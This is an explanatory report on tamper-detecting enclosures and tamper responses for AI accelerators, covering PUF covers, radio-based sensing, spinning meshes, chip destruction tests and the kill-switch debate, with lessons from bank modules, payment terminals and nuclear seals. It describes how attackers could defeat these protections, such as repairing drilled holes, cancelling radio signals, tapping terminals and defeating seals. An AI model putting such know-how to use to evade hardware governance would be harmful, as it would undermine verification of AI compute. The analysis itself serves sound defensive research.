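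Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers to find how much the values vary between them, then drilled into several. They looked for holes of 0.3 mm or more because they judged that a smaller one would be of little use to an attacker. A single 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode moved 127 of the 128 values far enough to change their symbols. A hole near the middle of another cover changed 47. They calculate that any such hole destroys at least 23 values, or about 80 bits of the key material, so an attacker who knew all the other values would still face around 2^80 guesses. To run these experiments, they had to switch off the check for cut electrodes, which would have caught every hole.

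Repairing the damage left an attacker far fewer bits to guess. In one test, the researchers drilled a 5 mm hole, reconnected the electrodes with very thin copper wire and held an electromagnetic probe over the chip below. Only 18 values changed, leaving 62 bits to guess, which the researchers concede is no longer out of reach. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values were wrong, or about 28 bits. An ordinary computer can try the roughly 200 million combinations, but the attacker would first need to read the remaining 120 values through the hole. In both cases, the total capacitance at some points still changed enough to raise the alarm.

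Immler and colleagues also made the 5 mm test easier for the attacker by decapping the chip beforehand, leaving out the heatsink, and repairing one layer of electrodes from the inside before mounting the cover. But they couldn't test patching a hole with a piece of another cover, because their laser couldn't cut the material. The operator of a large data center might have thousands of covers to practice on and could buy a better laser. A 0.1 mm drill might also fit between the electrodes.

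The cover worked between −20 and +60 °C in tests with three covers and one measuring circuit. Temperature shifted the values by less than 130 units, compared with intervals about 500 units wide. Even so, three to five values could come out wrong, and the error-correcting code has to correct them. The margin for detecting an attack is small, because the repaired 0.3 mm hole produced only eight errors. The code therefore has to tolerate five errors caused by temperature but reject eight. An attacker can also keep temperature from adding errors by working at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover.

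Immler and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for a finished device. Each value had an error rate of up to 0.1 percent at room temperature, so about one start in eight could have at least one error for the code to correct. After an aging test with heat and humidity, most values returned to normal, but those in the folded flaps at the edges did not always. The researchers attribute this to the absence of the resin that would normally hold the flaps in place. The aging test did not include the measuring circuit, and neither test involved vibration or flowing coolant.

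The cover contains about 0.13 mm of plastic. By the formula in the previous section, the plastic would add about 550 °C if it lay directly between a 700-watt chip and its cooler. It would add only about 23 °C if a metal plate first spread the heat evenly over the whole 14 cm square. This might make a heat-conducting cover feasible, but it is only a calculation, and coolant pipes would need holes in the mesh, which is designed to detect them.

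### What a PUF does while the device is running

A PUF protects a device best when the device is switched off, because the key does not exist anywhere. Once the device starts, it has to rebuild the key and decrypt its secrets, leaving them unencrypted in memory. Someone who breaks in then does not need the cover to be intact, so the device has to detect the intrusion and erase the memory, just like an HSM with a battery.

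Petrie and Aarne warn that generating a key from a PUF may take seconds, while active sensing can respond in something closer to milliseconds. In Immler and colleagues' cover, however, one sweep of all 128 values took about 38 milliseconds, and the tenfold measurement at startup took 384 milliseconds, not counting the remaining steps of key generation. They think a fully parallel circuit could do a sweep in under 5 milliseconds. The check for cut electrodes is quicker than a sweep and is the main defense against a fast drill.

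*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes this combination for AI chips, with a PUF to protect the enclosure while the power is off and active probing after startup. The device still needs some stored energy to erase its memory if the attacker cuts the power. Because a data center keeps its accelerators running most of the time, the PUF would be most useful during shipping, storage and repairs, and the active sensors would provide most of the protection in between.

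Petrie and Aarne add that losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator needs that key to decrypt something it cannot run without.

### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh or cover only monitors the surface. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) uses radio waves to monitor the space inside a metal case. The waves bounce off the walls, boards and cables, and inserting a needle or opening the lid changes the echoes.

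1. In a trusted place, one antenna inside the case transmits at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. A second antenna records how strongly each one arrives.
2. The system takes more readings while the computer works normally, and drops the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuate most.
3. In operation it repeats the measurement and compares the strength a at each frequency with the original strength b, using d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²). An unchanged signal gives 0, and one that has doubled gives 0.2.
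4. It averages d over all the frequencies and raises the alarm if the average is too high.

To test this, the researchers had a robot lower metal needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminum box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. They then tested a running Dell server with a 1 mm needle inserted 40 mm deep. For ten days they switched the processors between idle and full load about every three hours, which made the processor temperature swing by more than 20 °C. With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

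The needle could reach the inside of the server through 170 holes, but Staat and colleagues tested only the 117 where detection was easier. Nearly all of the 53 they left out were in areas the radio waves barely reached. More antennas might cover these areas. The system is also weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of the walls, so the underside of a circuit board mounted near the bottom of the case might be open to attack.

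The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the researchers set the threshold after seeing the data. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, ten days without a false alarm would only rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above one every 3.3 days. Ruling out more than one per device per century, a rate that would already be costly for a large site, would take about 300 device-years without a false alarm, for example 300 enclosures running for a year.

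The measurements are also slow. One reading took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips. The prototype averaged ten readings, so if those times are for single readings, an average took 2.5 or 7 seconds. Staat and colleagues had not tried to optimize the speed. In the experiments, the robot waited for each measurement to finish, which an attacker would not do.

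They did not drill into a running system or test plastic needles that carry a very thin wire, which might be much harder to detect. The measuring equipment stood outside the case, where an intruder could have reached it. They also note that a shipped device would face greater extremes of temperature and humidity, plus vibration and shocks. The method is more practical than foil after a legitimate repair, because a technician can close the case and record a new reference, whereas a mesh that someone has cut open is useless. The operator must not be able to do the same, so recording a new reference would need the verifier's permission.

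### Adding a programmable reflector

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that Staat and colleagues had not addressed. They assumed that the echoes inside a computer are too complicated for an attacker to predict, but an attacker who builds an exact copy of the computer could measure them. The attacker could then find out how a needle changes the signal and transmit a second signal that cancels the change. This is a serious concern with accelerators, because an operator with 20,000 identical servers already has the copies.

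Their defense is a panel of 64 small reflectors that software can switch individually between two states. The panel changes the echoes, so an attacker who doesn't know the current setting doesn't know which signal to send. The researchers installed the panel in a desktop computer and lowered a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions.

They simulated the cancellation attack from their measurements, assuming, generously to the attacker, that the attacker could feed a signal directly into the receiver. An attacker who knew the panel's setting could hide most of the needle's effect. One who knew only the average effect over many settings did much worse, and at the frequencies where the panel worked best, the system missed fewer than 10 percent of the insertions. Security therefore depends on keeping the settings secret, so the panel's controller, which was outside the enclosure in the experiment,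 has to be inside it too.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues wanted to use a much narrower band of frequencies, since radio regulations may not allow a transmitter to occupy a band 7 gigahertz wide. With the full band, the system detected the needle at every position. With a band of only 20 megahertz around 4.79 gigahertz, it missed the needle at 77 percent of the positions. Other settings of the panel lowered this to between 36 and 70 percent, and the result also depended on the frequency. A running fan made detection worse unless they first adjusted the panel to minimize the fan's effect. The table gives their results for a 20-megahertz band. False alarms are the share of readings without a needle that set off the alarm.

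| Fan and threshold | Random settings: false alarms | Random settings: needles missed | Adjusted panel: false alarms | Adjusted panel: needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 23.8% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83.4% | 6.9% | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Fan on, new threshold | 0% | 77.0% | 0% | 22.8% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent is far too high, because at one reading per second the alarm would go off about every 42 seconds. The usable result is in the bottom row, where the adjusted panel misses 22.8 percent of the needles. Its false-alarm rate is zero, again because the threshold was set above every normal reading.

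An accelerator server in an air-cooled rack has several powerful fans, whereas the experiment had only one. Liquid cooling would remove some of them, but water strongly absorbs radio waves at these frequencies. Coolant in metal pipes would not affect the radio signal, but bubbles or movement in plastic hoses might register as an intrusion. The 2.5 mm holes in Staat and colleagues' lid were much smaller than the wavelengths of 3 to 14 cm, so hardly any signal escaped. Larger openings for thick cables or air ducts would need metal screening to keep the waves in and outside signals out.

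### Spinning the mesh

Götte and Scheuermann rotate a cheap, coarse mesh around the computer at high speed. An attacker has to stop the mesh without setting off the alarm, work on it while it is moving, or get past it near the axis.

1. The computer stands still in the middle, and a motor turns the mesh around it.
2. A circuit on the mesh monitors the tracks for damage, as in an ordinary HSM.
3. An accelerometer on the mesh measures the outward acceleration, ω²r, where ω is the speed of rotation and r the distance from the axis. If the mesh slows by 10 percent, the acceleration falls by 19 percent.
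4. If the tracks are damaged or the mesh slows down, the module erases its secrets.

Götte and Scheuermann put the accelerometer on the rotating mesh because an attacker might cut the shaft and leave the motor turning while the mesh stands still. In a brief description of the design, Staat and colleagues give the speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute. At that speed, a point 10 cm from the axis moves at about 5 meters per second and undergoes 28 times the acceleration of gravity. A person can't rotate with the mesh while working on it, so Götte and Scheuermann expect that tampering with it would require some kind of robot.

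The axis is the weak spot, because the mesh moves at only half a meter per second one centimeter from it, and the shaft hardly moves at all. Götte and Scheuermann suggest extra protection there, or a more complicated motion without a fixed axis, but they leave hardening the shaft to whoever builds a product.

Their prototype showed that they could power the rotating part and exchange data with it, and that an automotive accelerometer could serve as a brake sensor. They tested the accelerometer without the vertical strips of mesh that would close the sides. They conclude that the design already provides a useful level of security. They base this judgment on how the parts performed, since an accelerometer test does not measure how small an intrusion the complete mesh would detect or how often it would give a false alarm.

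A spinning mesh can have gaps that let air through, which would help with cooling. Power cables, network cables and coolant pipes are harder to accommodate because they have to reach the stationary computer along the axis, where the protection is weakest. An accelerator also needs far more of them than a module that stores keys. The motor and bearings wear out, and vibration from nearby pumps could be mistaken for an attempt to slow the mesh. The edge of a rotor large enough for a rack, with a radius of half a meter, would move at 26 meters per second at 500 revolutions per minute. The design seems more plausible for a small guarantee processor than for the accelerators it supervises.

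In slides on the design, Götte and Scheuermann define an HSM as a device that is always powered and destroys its contents when it loses power. The backup supply for a spinning mesh therefore has to run a motor as well as a sensor, including during transport if the secrets are already inside.

### TamperSec's claims

The company TamperSec develops enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a post on the forum LessWrong recruiting engineers for work that included designing and prototyping hardware, jonathan h wrote that the product prevents "nanometer modifications at AI chips". According to the post, it stops attackers from extracting confidential data, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The post contains no test results, and TamperSec does not appear to have published any measurements of its enclosures.

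*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed ways to verify compliance, and cites a 2026 work by Happel. This shows that researchers take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that an enclosure works.

The thinnest needle in the published tests was 0.1 mm, or 100,000 nanometers, across. TamperSec's claim could still be reasonable if it means that nobody can bring the necessary tools to the chip without setting off an alarm. A focused ion beam can alter circuits at the nanometer scale, but it works in a vacuum chamber, so the attacker must first remove the chip from the server. An enclosure that reliably detects the chip's removal would prevent that attack without sensing anything as small as a nanometer. It might not stop a thin probe that picks up signals while the accelerator runs in place.

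## Tests of erasing keys and destroying the chip

When a sensor detects a break-in, the device can erase its secrets, permanently disable itself, or both. Makers of cryptographic modules have relied on erasure for decades. The public evidence on deliberately destroying an AI accelerator consists of a few design sketches and one small series of tests.

### What erasure protects

Zeroization can be very fast because the device keeps its files encrypted and erases only the key, which is 32 bytes long for AES-256. An intruder can then copy the files but not read them.

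Data in use takes longer to erase. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which may hold part of a model unencrypted. At 3,000 gigabytes per second, overwriting all of it would take about 27 milliseconds, and the accelerator would need power throughout. Cutting the power also clears this type of memory, but only after a delay. A key fused into the chip is harder to remove. Fuses keep their state without power and a blown fuse cannot be restored, so the device would have to blow more fuses until the key was unreadable.

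Erasing the keys hurts an operator who wants to hide the tampering, because the verifier will notice the missing receipts. It does less against an operator who tampers openly, who can do without receipts and can still run computations on the accelerator without its keys.

### One leaked copy of the firmware

Designers could try to make erasing the key also disable the accelerator by encrypting something the chip cannot run without. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware or the tuned coefficients that the chip needs to work properly. If a break-in destroys the key, the chip cannot decrypt this data and will not start.

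Encrypting each accelerator's firmware with its own key may fail against a sophisticated operator. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators. Extracting one key does not reveal anything about the others, but all 100,000 encrypted files contain the same firmware. A single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a decrypted copy, which the operator could then load onto every device. Secure boot would probably not prevent this, since the leaked firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.

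Coefficients that differ from chip to chip would be more secure, because one chip's values would be of little use on another. But an operator who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could work them out again for each chip. Petrie and colleagues propose wiping the start-up code as a makeshift method for early systems. An operator could undo this too if a copy of the code from an intact device works as a replacement.

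### Disabling the chip permanently

The tamper response therefore has to damage the accelerator itself to stop an overt operator. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this but report no tests of them.

Capacitors could charge during normal operation and, when a sensor detects tampering, release a voltage that the chip cannot withstand. This needs only fairly simple extra circuits and no change to the main chip, so it suits retrofits. It may be difficult to damage the right parts. If the surge burned out only the power supply on the circuit board, a well-equipped operator could replace it and keep the processor.

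Antifuses are tiny memory cells that start out disconnected and become permanently connected when the chip applies a high voltage. Designers could spread thousands or millions of them through an accelerator that works only while they are in a particular state. A tamper alarm would then switch many of them at once, causing damage all over the chip. Manufacturers have to build this in from the start. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also notes that switching antifuses needs a separate high-voltage source, which an attacker might disable first.

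The remaining method is to destroy the chip physically. Petrie and Aarne's version would use intense local heat, and they call it more experimental than the other two methods.

| Method | Speed once triggered | Can it go on finished accelerators? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-voltage from capacitors | Probably milliseconds or less, but unmeasured | Yes | Design sketch |
| Antifuses in the chip | Depends on how many it can write at once | No | Design sketch, using an established type of memory |
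| Physical destruction | Probably milliseconds or less, but unmeasured | In principle | Eight tests on an older GPU |

How fast the device must respond depends on the attacker's tool. If a drill breaks through the wall 20 mm from the circuits and advances at 10 mm per second, the device has two seconds to detect it and respond. The capacitive cover in the previous section completes a full sweep in 38 milliseconds, which leaves nearly all of that time for the response. The radio system may need 2.5 seconds or more for an averaged reading, in which case even an instant response would come too late. Antifuses could also be too slow, since writing a million one after another would take 10 seconds if each took 10 microseconds.

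### The 2025 destruction tests

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, describes the only public tests of this kind. The speaker, whose funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wanted a cheap alternative to custom-built destruction mechanisms. The speaker and licensed specialists tried eight arrangements on Nvidia's P100, a data center GPU from 2016.

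Four of the eight tests succeeded. Two pulverized the chip, one shattered it, and one destroyed the GPU. In a fifth test, the chip only came loose. The other three failed or had unclear results, and in one of them the chip stayed intact. Two of the four successes used a different method from the one the talk recommends, so the recommended method destroyed the chip in two of six attempts. The arrangements differed, and these tests show that the details determine whether the chip survives.

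The talk describes the method as reliable when properly set up and suitable for immediate deployment. The eight tests can't support that claim, because each arrangement was tried only once. A single success is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. To show a rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence, testers would need about 299 successes in a row. The rate matters a great deal against an overt operator, because if the mechanism failed on one in ten of a site's 20,000 accelerators, about 2,000 would survive, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

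The researchers also triggered the destruction themselves, not through a tamper sensor. BSides Las Vegas lists connecting the two as future work. Nobody has therefore shown in public that an enclosure can detect an intruder and destroy the accelerator in time. Newer accelerators may behave differently from a P100. The B200, for example, has two large pieces of silicon, and the mechanism would have to destroy both.

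According to the talk, destruction protects better than zeroization because an adversary with enough time can image a chip and recover its secrets or design. This is a good argument for destroying the chip to protect fused keys and the design, which zeroization leaves intact. Destruction adds little protection for keys that the device has already cleared from memory.

The destructive component costs about $9, but a data center would also need permits, trained staff, approval for transport and a way to contain the blast. The talk proposes a sealed unit that people could ship and handle without a license, but leaves its development and certification to future work. Until such a unit is available, a false alarm could injure a technician as well as ruin an accelerator.

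### What false alarms would cost

An illustrative site with 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each has $4 billion of hardware. With one false trigger per 1,000 devices a year, it would lose 100 accelerators annually, worth $4 million. An operator could probably bear that loss, which is 0.1 percent of the hardware's value. At one false trigger per 100 devices, the loss would be $40 million a year.

If the devices only erased their keys, false alarms would cost much less. An accelerator that lasts four years loses about $27 in value per day. If restoring its keys took a week, 100 false alarms would cost around $19,000 in idle hardware, plus the technicians' time.

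These averages assume that false alarms are independent, but a cooling failure or an earthquake could set off many devices at once. If one such event triggered 1 percent of the site's devices, it would destroy $40 million of hardware in a few minutes.

Protection against sabotaged sensors also makes false alarms more likely. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't disarm the device by disabling one part. If each sensor has one false trigger per 1,000 years, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year with ten sensors per device, instead of 100 with one. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses, but an attacker would then have to disable only nine of the ten sensors instead of all ten.

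By the same calculation as for the radio system, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 device-years without a false trigger to show that fewer than one in 1,000 devices would trigger falsely each year.

### Stopping the chip without destroying it

Petrie proposes an off-switch that needs no alarm. It consists of the thousands of small security blocks that Ansari compares with the flexHEG design, and it works like a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when nobody is holding it down:

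1. When the chip starts, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the operator passes it to the authority that issues licenses.
3. The authority signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

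Each license is tied to one random number, so the operator can't use the same license twice. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block gets two licenses a day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit number matches any earlier one is about 10^−25.

This design, which has not been built, avoids the problem with leaked firmware because the chip contains only a public key. It also makes mistakes easier to reverse, since a chip that stops for lack of a license will run again when it receives one. However, the authority must now protect a private key. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licenses, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a license.

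### The kill-switch objection

A circuit that can stop or destroy an accelerator is also a target for sabotage. In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects any built-in control that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in hardware that runs medical scanners and air traffic systems as well as AI. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose such controls, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off.

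Chinese officials had raised this concern a few days earlier. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling its chips. A statement quoted by TRT World also mentions the American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor.

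The lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, is about verifying where chips are. By November 2026 it was under consideration for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. The Chinese regulator raised both locating chips and disabling them in the same complaint, though the two are different.

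The risk comes from states as well as outside hackers. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a weakness in the flexHEG hardware that shuts down a rival's accelerators on a signal or at a set time. The state could also introduce subtle errors that hold back the rival's research, a tactic they compare to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This answers part of Nvidia's objection, but the sensors may still react to conditions an outsider can influence. If unusual temperatures count as tampering, for example, someone who hacked the building's cooling system might trigger the response in thousands of devices.

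The five-of-seven rule for updates prevents any single government from imposing its own rules. If the rule also covers expiring licenses, though, any three governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If only three signatures were required, five governments would have to refuse, but a thief would need only three keys. Petrie and Aarne also discuss a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. It would limit the harm from a shutdown, but the authorities could not repair a security flaw in that fallback without the operator's cooperation.

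Open designs address the secrecy that Nvidia and the Chinese regulator both object to, because it is harder to hide a shutdown command in hardware that outsiders can audit. But an openly documented off-switch is still a single point of failure, because it stops the chip when someone steals or withholds the keys.

The surest way to avoid a kill switch is to collect evidence without being able to disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEGs limited to verification would give states no coercive power they did not already have. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a much simpler form of monitoring, optional software that reports on a customer's GPUs but cannot change their settings. The finished service, Fleet Intelligence, also checks the GPUs' integrity with Nvidia's attestation system. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that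 on November 30, 2026, the company said it would require AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service. If an operator removes the software, the reports stop but the accelerators keep running.

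## The record of certified modules, payment terminals and seals

Prototypes show what a sensor can detect under good conditions. Banks, shops and nuclear inspectors have relied on tamper protection for decades, so their experience also shows what happens when people other than the designers install, repair and inspect the devices. Nobody seems to have published a successful attack on the enclosure of IBM's best bank modules, but researchers in Cambridge got past the tamper protection of a certified payment terminal with a paperclip, and a team at Los Alamos defeated every security seal it studied closely.

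### Bank modules

IBM's 4758, a plug-in card that protected cryptographic keys for banks and other users, was the first module to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes its enclosure as a dense, multilayer mesh of non-metallic conductor. IBM embedded the mesh in a resin with a similar appearance and similar chemical properties, which makes the two hard for an attacker to tell apart or separate. The metal shell around it mainly prevents accidental damage and reduces electromagnetic leaks. IBM's next model, the 4764, and a device from Private Machines also reached Level 4.

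A FIPS certificate applies to one version of a module. An enclosure with coolant pipes and a kilowatt of heat inside would need its own certificate, even if it used IBM's mesh. The certificate also doesn't include an estimate of what an attack would cost, so a verifier can't use it to tell whether an operator would need $10,000 or $10 million to get in.

Maintenance used to be a common way into such modules. Ross Anderson, one of the Cambridge researchers, recalls that in the 1980s an engineer who came to change the battery could disable the tamper sensors and then take the keys on the next visit. Manufacturers fixed this by moving the batteries outside the protected part, as IBM did with the 4758, so nobody has a legitimate reason to open that part. Accelerator makers could move power supplies outside too, but the accelerators have to stay inside, and they also fail. If a rack of 72 accelerators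 had interruptions at the Llama 3 rate, and one in ten required a technician to open the rack, it would be opened roughly every ten months.

An intruder may still be able to read data from a module after its power is cut. Drimer and colleagues note that memory can keep its contents for seconds or even minutes after losing power if the temperature or voltage is extreme. Data that has been in the same cells for a long time can also leave an imprint. Some designs therefore overwrite the keys as well as cutting the power.

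The best-known break of the 4758 exploited its software interface. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge extracted keys with commands that IBM's banking software accepted. They needed an insider's access to the module and a circuit board that cost about $1,000, but they didn't have to open the enclosure. The attack therefore didn't test the mesh, and it is only weak evidence that the mesh is strong, since an attacker has little reason to drill when the software offers an easier route.

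A flexHEG would have a similar interface, through which the guarantee processor receives licenses, new rules and descriptions of the work it should check. The operator needs to use this interface every day. Bond and Clayton had to assume an attacker with an insider's access, which a data center operator has from the start.

### Payment terminals

A payment terminal is in some ways a better comparison for a governed accelerator than a bank module, because its holder may be the attacker. The merchant buys the terminal and can handle it freely, but the terminal has to protect the customer's card details and PIN. Criminals can use these to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash.

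Visa's approval rules at the time did put a price on attacks. A terminal passed if it met any one of four conditions:

- defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal
- the terminal would detect a device inserted to steal PINs
- inserting such a device would take more than ten hours
- inserting it would cost more than $25,000

Drimer and colleagues examined two of the most widely used payment terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, both approved by Visa. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack. They read card details and PINs from both models with a paperclip, a needle, some wire and a small recording circuit. With some practice, they could attach the tap in minutes. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of the four conditions. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop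 for a BBC program, with the owner's consent, and the tamper sensors did not react.

Most of the individual protections worked as intended. The Ingenico terminal had a switch that detected when the case was opened, a sensor mesh across a whole layer of the circuit board, and a processor set in resin with a second mesh around it. These protected the banks' own keys fairly well. But the line between the customer's card and the processor carried the card details and the PIN unencrypted, and an attacker could reach part of that line. British banks could have issued cards that support encrypted PINs, but they chose cheaper ones, which saved perhaps $1 per card on 70 million accounts.

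An industry insider told the researchers that each part of a closely related product met or exceeded industry best practice, but that the designers of each part had no guidance on how it fitted into the whole. They lacked this guidance despite 726 pages of core specifications, 2,126 pages of test documents and another 810 pages from Visa. Drimer and colleagues recommend a short public document that lists every security boundary, the data that crosses it, and the assumptions that designers on each side make about the other side.

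The flexHEG design could fail in the same way, because different companies might build the accelerator, the network card and the enclosure. Suppose the enclosure's designers assume that Nvidia encrypts the traffic on the NVLink cables between accelerators, while Nvidia assumes that the cables run inside the enclosure. The operator could then read or alter that traffic, even if both had done their own work well.

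Drimer and colleagues also describe an attack they had not tried, in which a criminal leaves a very thin circuit in the card slot. It would bypass all the tamper sensors, since the slot has to be open for the terminal to work. They doubt that any compact, cheap terminal could meet the requirements for resisting it. Accelerator enclosures also need openings for power and data, and in some designs for coolant.

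### Who pays the laboratory

The two terminals had passed their tests, and Drimer and colleagues blame this partly on incentives. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays for the evaluation, so cheap, lenient laboratories attract more business. Visa or a government agency has to approve the laboratories, but the researchers found no sign that an agency had ever withdrawn approval.

The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the scheme there, told the researchers that a laboratory had evaluated the terminal but no official body had certified it, so GCHQ was not responsible for the result. The banks' trade association, APACS, had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report and refused to name the laboratory. APACS denied that the evaluation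 was defective, said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that very few terminals in Britain had been compromised, and kept the terminals in use. At the time, the researchers knew of two criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

One proposal is that the people who rely on a device should evaluate it or, failing that, a hostile laboratory should. The same proposal includes rewards of $10,000 or $100,000 for each flaw, depending on the level of the certificate. The bodies that license the laboratories would pay the rewards, so a careless laboratory would cost its own regulator money.

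Treaty partners are in a better position than shoppers because they rely on the enclosure themselves, have capable laboratories, and have every reason to distrust the other side's product. However, a state that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret because, if both sides use the same enclosure, the flaw would also let that state cheat on its own accelerators.

### Security seals

The early, improvised version of a flexHEG would depend partly on seals, so it matters how often they fail. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the most extensive public tests. The team counts a seal as defeated if someone can open it and then reseal or replace it without the usual inspection detecting this.

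In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that they had defeated all 94 seal designs they studied, from adhesive tape to electronic seals, with simple tools that one person could carry. A decade later, Johnston (2006) reported in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that his team had defeated all 244 designs it studied, 46 of which were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

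| | 94 designs (1990s) | 244 designs (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
| Average time | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Range or median | 3 seconds to 125 minutes | median 43 seconds |
| Average cost of a first attack | $56 | $78 |
| Average cost of a repeat attack | "substantially less" | $0.62 |

The attack times are for a well-practiced attacker. Devising a successful attack took 2.3 hours on average, and half of the attacks took 12 minutes or less to devise, but learning to carry one out well often took much longer. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time. Electronic seals did no better than cheap mechanical ones. Johnston thinks this is partly because inspectors trust the electronic reader even when the seal shows obvious damage.

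The team often had to judge for itself what an inspector would notice. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, complain that clients rarely pay for blind tests with real inspectors. They also expect such tests to overstate how well the seals work, because security managers send their best inspectors, who know to look for tampering. At a 2006 conference, about 70 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance at identifying which food and drug packages a student had tampered with.

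A more careful examination would help in most cases. Of 289 attacks on 198 seal designs, Johnston and Garcia knew of no method that could reveal about 15 percent, even in a laboratory. A sufficiently thorough inspector might discover the other 85 percent or so, which would worry a covert operator who can't tell which seals the inspectors will take away for analysis.

Johnston estimates that about 60 percent of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30 percent have more complicated ones. For example, inspectors could carry a genuine seal for comparison, and users could dispose of old seals more carefully so that counterfeiters can't get parts. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports that users almost never make such changes.

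Johnston sees the main weakness of ordinary seals in how they store the evidence. An intruder can repair the damage or put on a fresh counterfeit. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, add that a counterfeit usually only has to look right on the surface. Johnston's team therefore built seals that start with a secret and lose it when someone opens the container. One of them, the Time Trap, works like this:

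1. At installation, the seal chooses a random number as its key, and the inspector keeps a copy.
2. When someone opens the container, the seal calculates a two-letter code from the key and the current time, and displays the code and the time.
3. It erases the key within microseconds.
4. An inspector who opens the container later should see the current time and the correct code for it. If the display shows an earlier time or a wrong code, someone else has already been inside.

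An intruder who replaced the seal would have to guess its code, with a 1 in 676 chance of being right. The parts for the prototype cost less than $8. An attestation key that an enclosure erases during a break-in works on the same principle, because an operator who hid the scratches still couldn't restore a key they never knew. The difficulties are similar too. Johnston and Warner's list begins with the complaint that "nobody is interested in better seals" and also includes battery life, false alarms and attackers who bypass the sensors.

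### What nuclear inspectors changed

Since the 1960s, the IAEA has used a copper-and-brass seal with a wire loop and a cap that has unique marks on the inside. Inspectors had to cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters to confirm its identity, so they couldn't verify it on site. The seal came from the domestic American program, where the government guards its own material. In a foreign country, the IAEA has to consider that the site's owner may cheat and may have decades to study a seal that doesn't change.

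The IAEA has since brought vulnerability assessors into the design process. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes how assessors took part from early on in developing an adhesive seal called VOID-3. Involving them early costs more and takes longer, but the designers can still fix the flaws the assessors find. In 2020, the agency drew up about 40 requirements for a new wire-loop seal, and in 2022 it announced that the seal was complete. Inspectors can check it on site with a handheld device.

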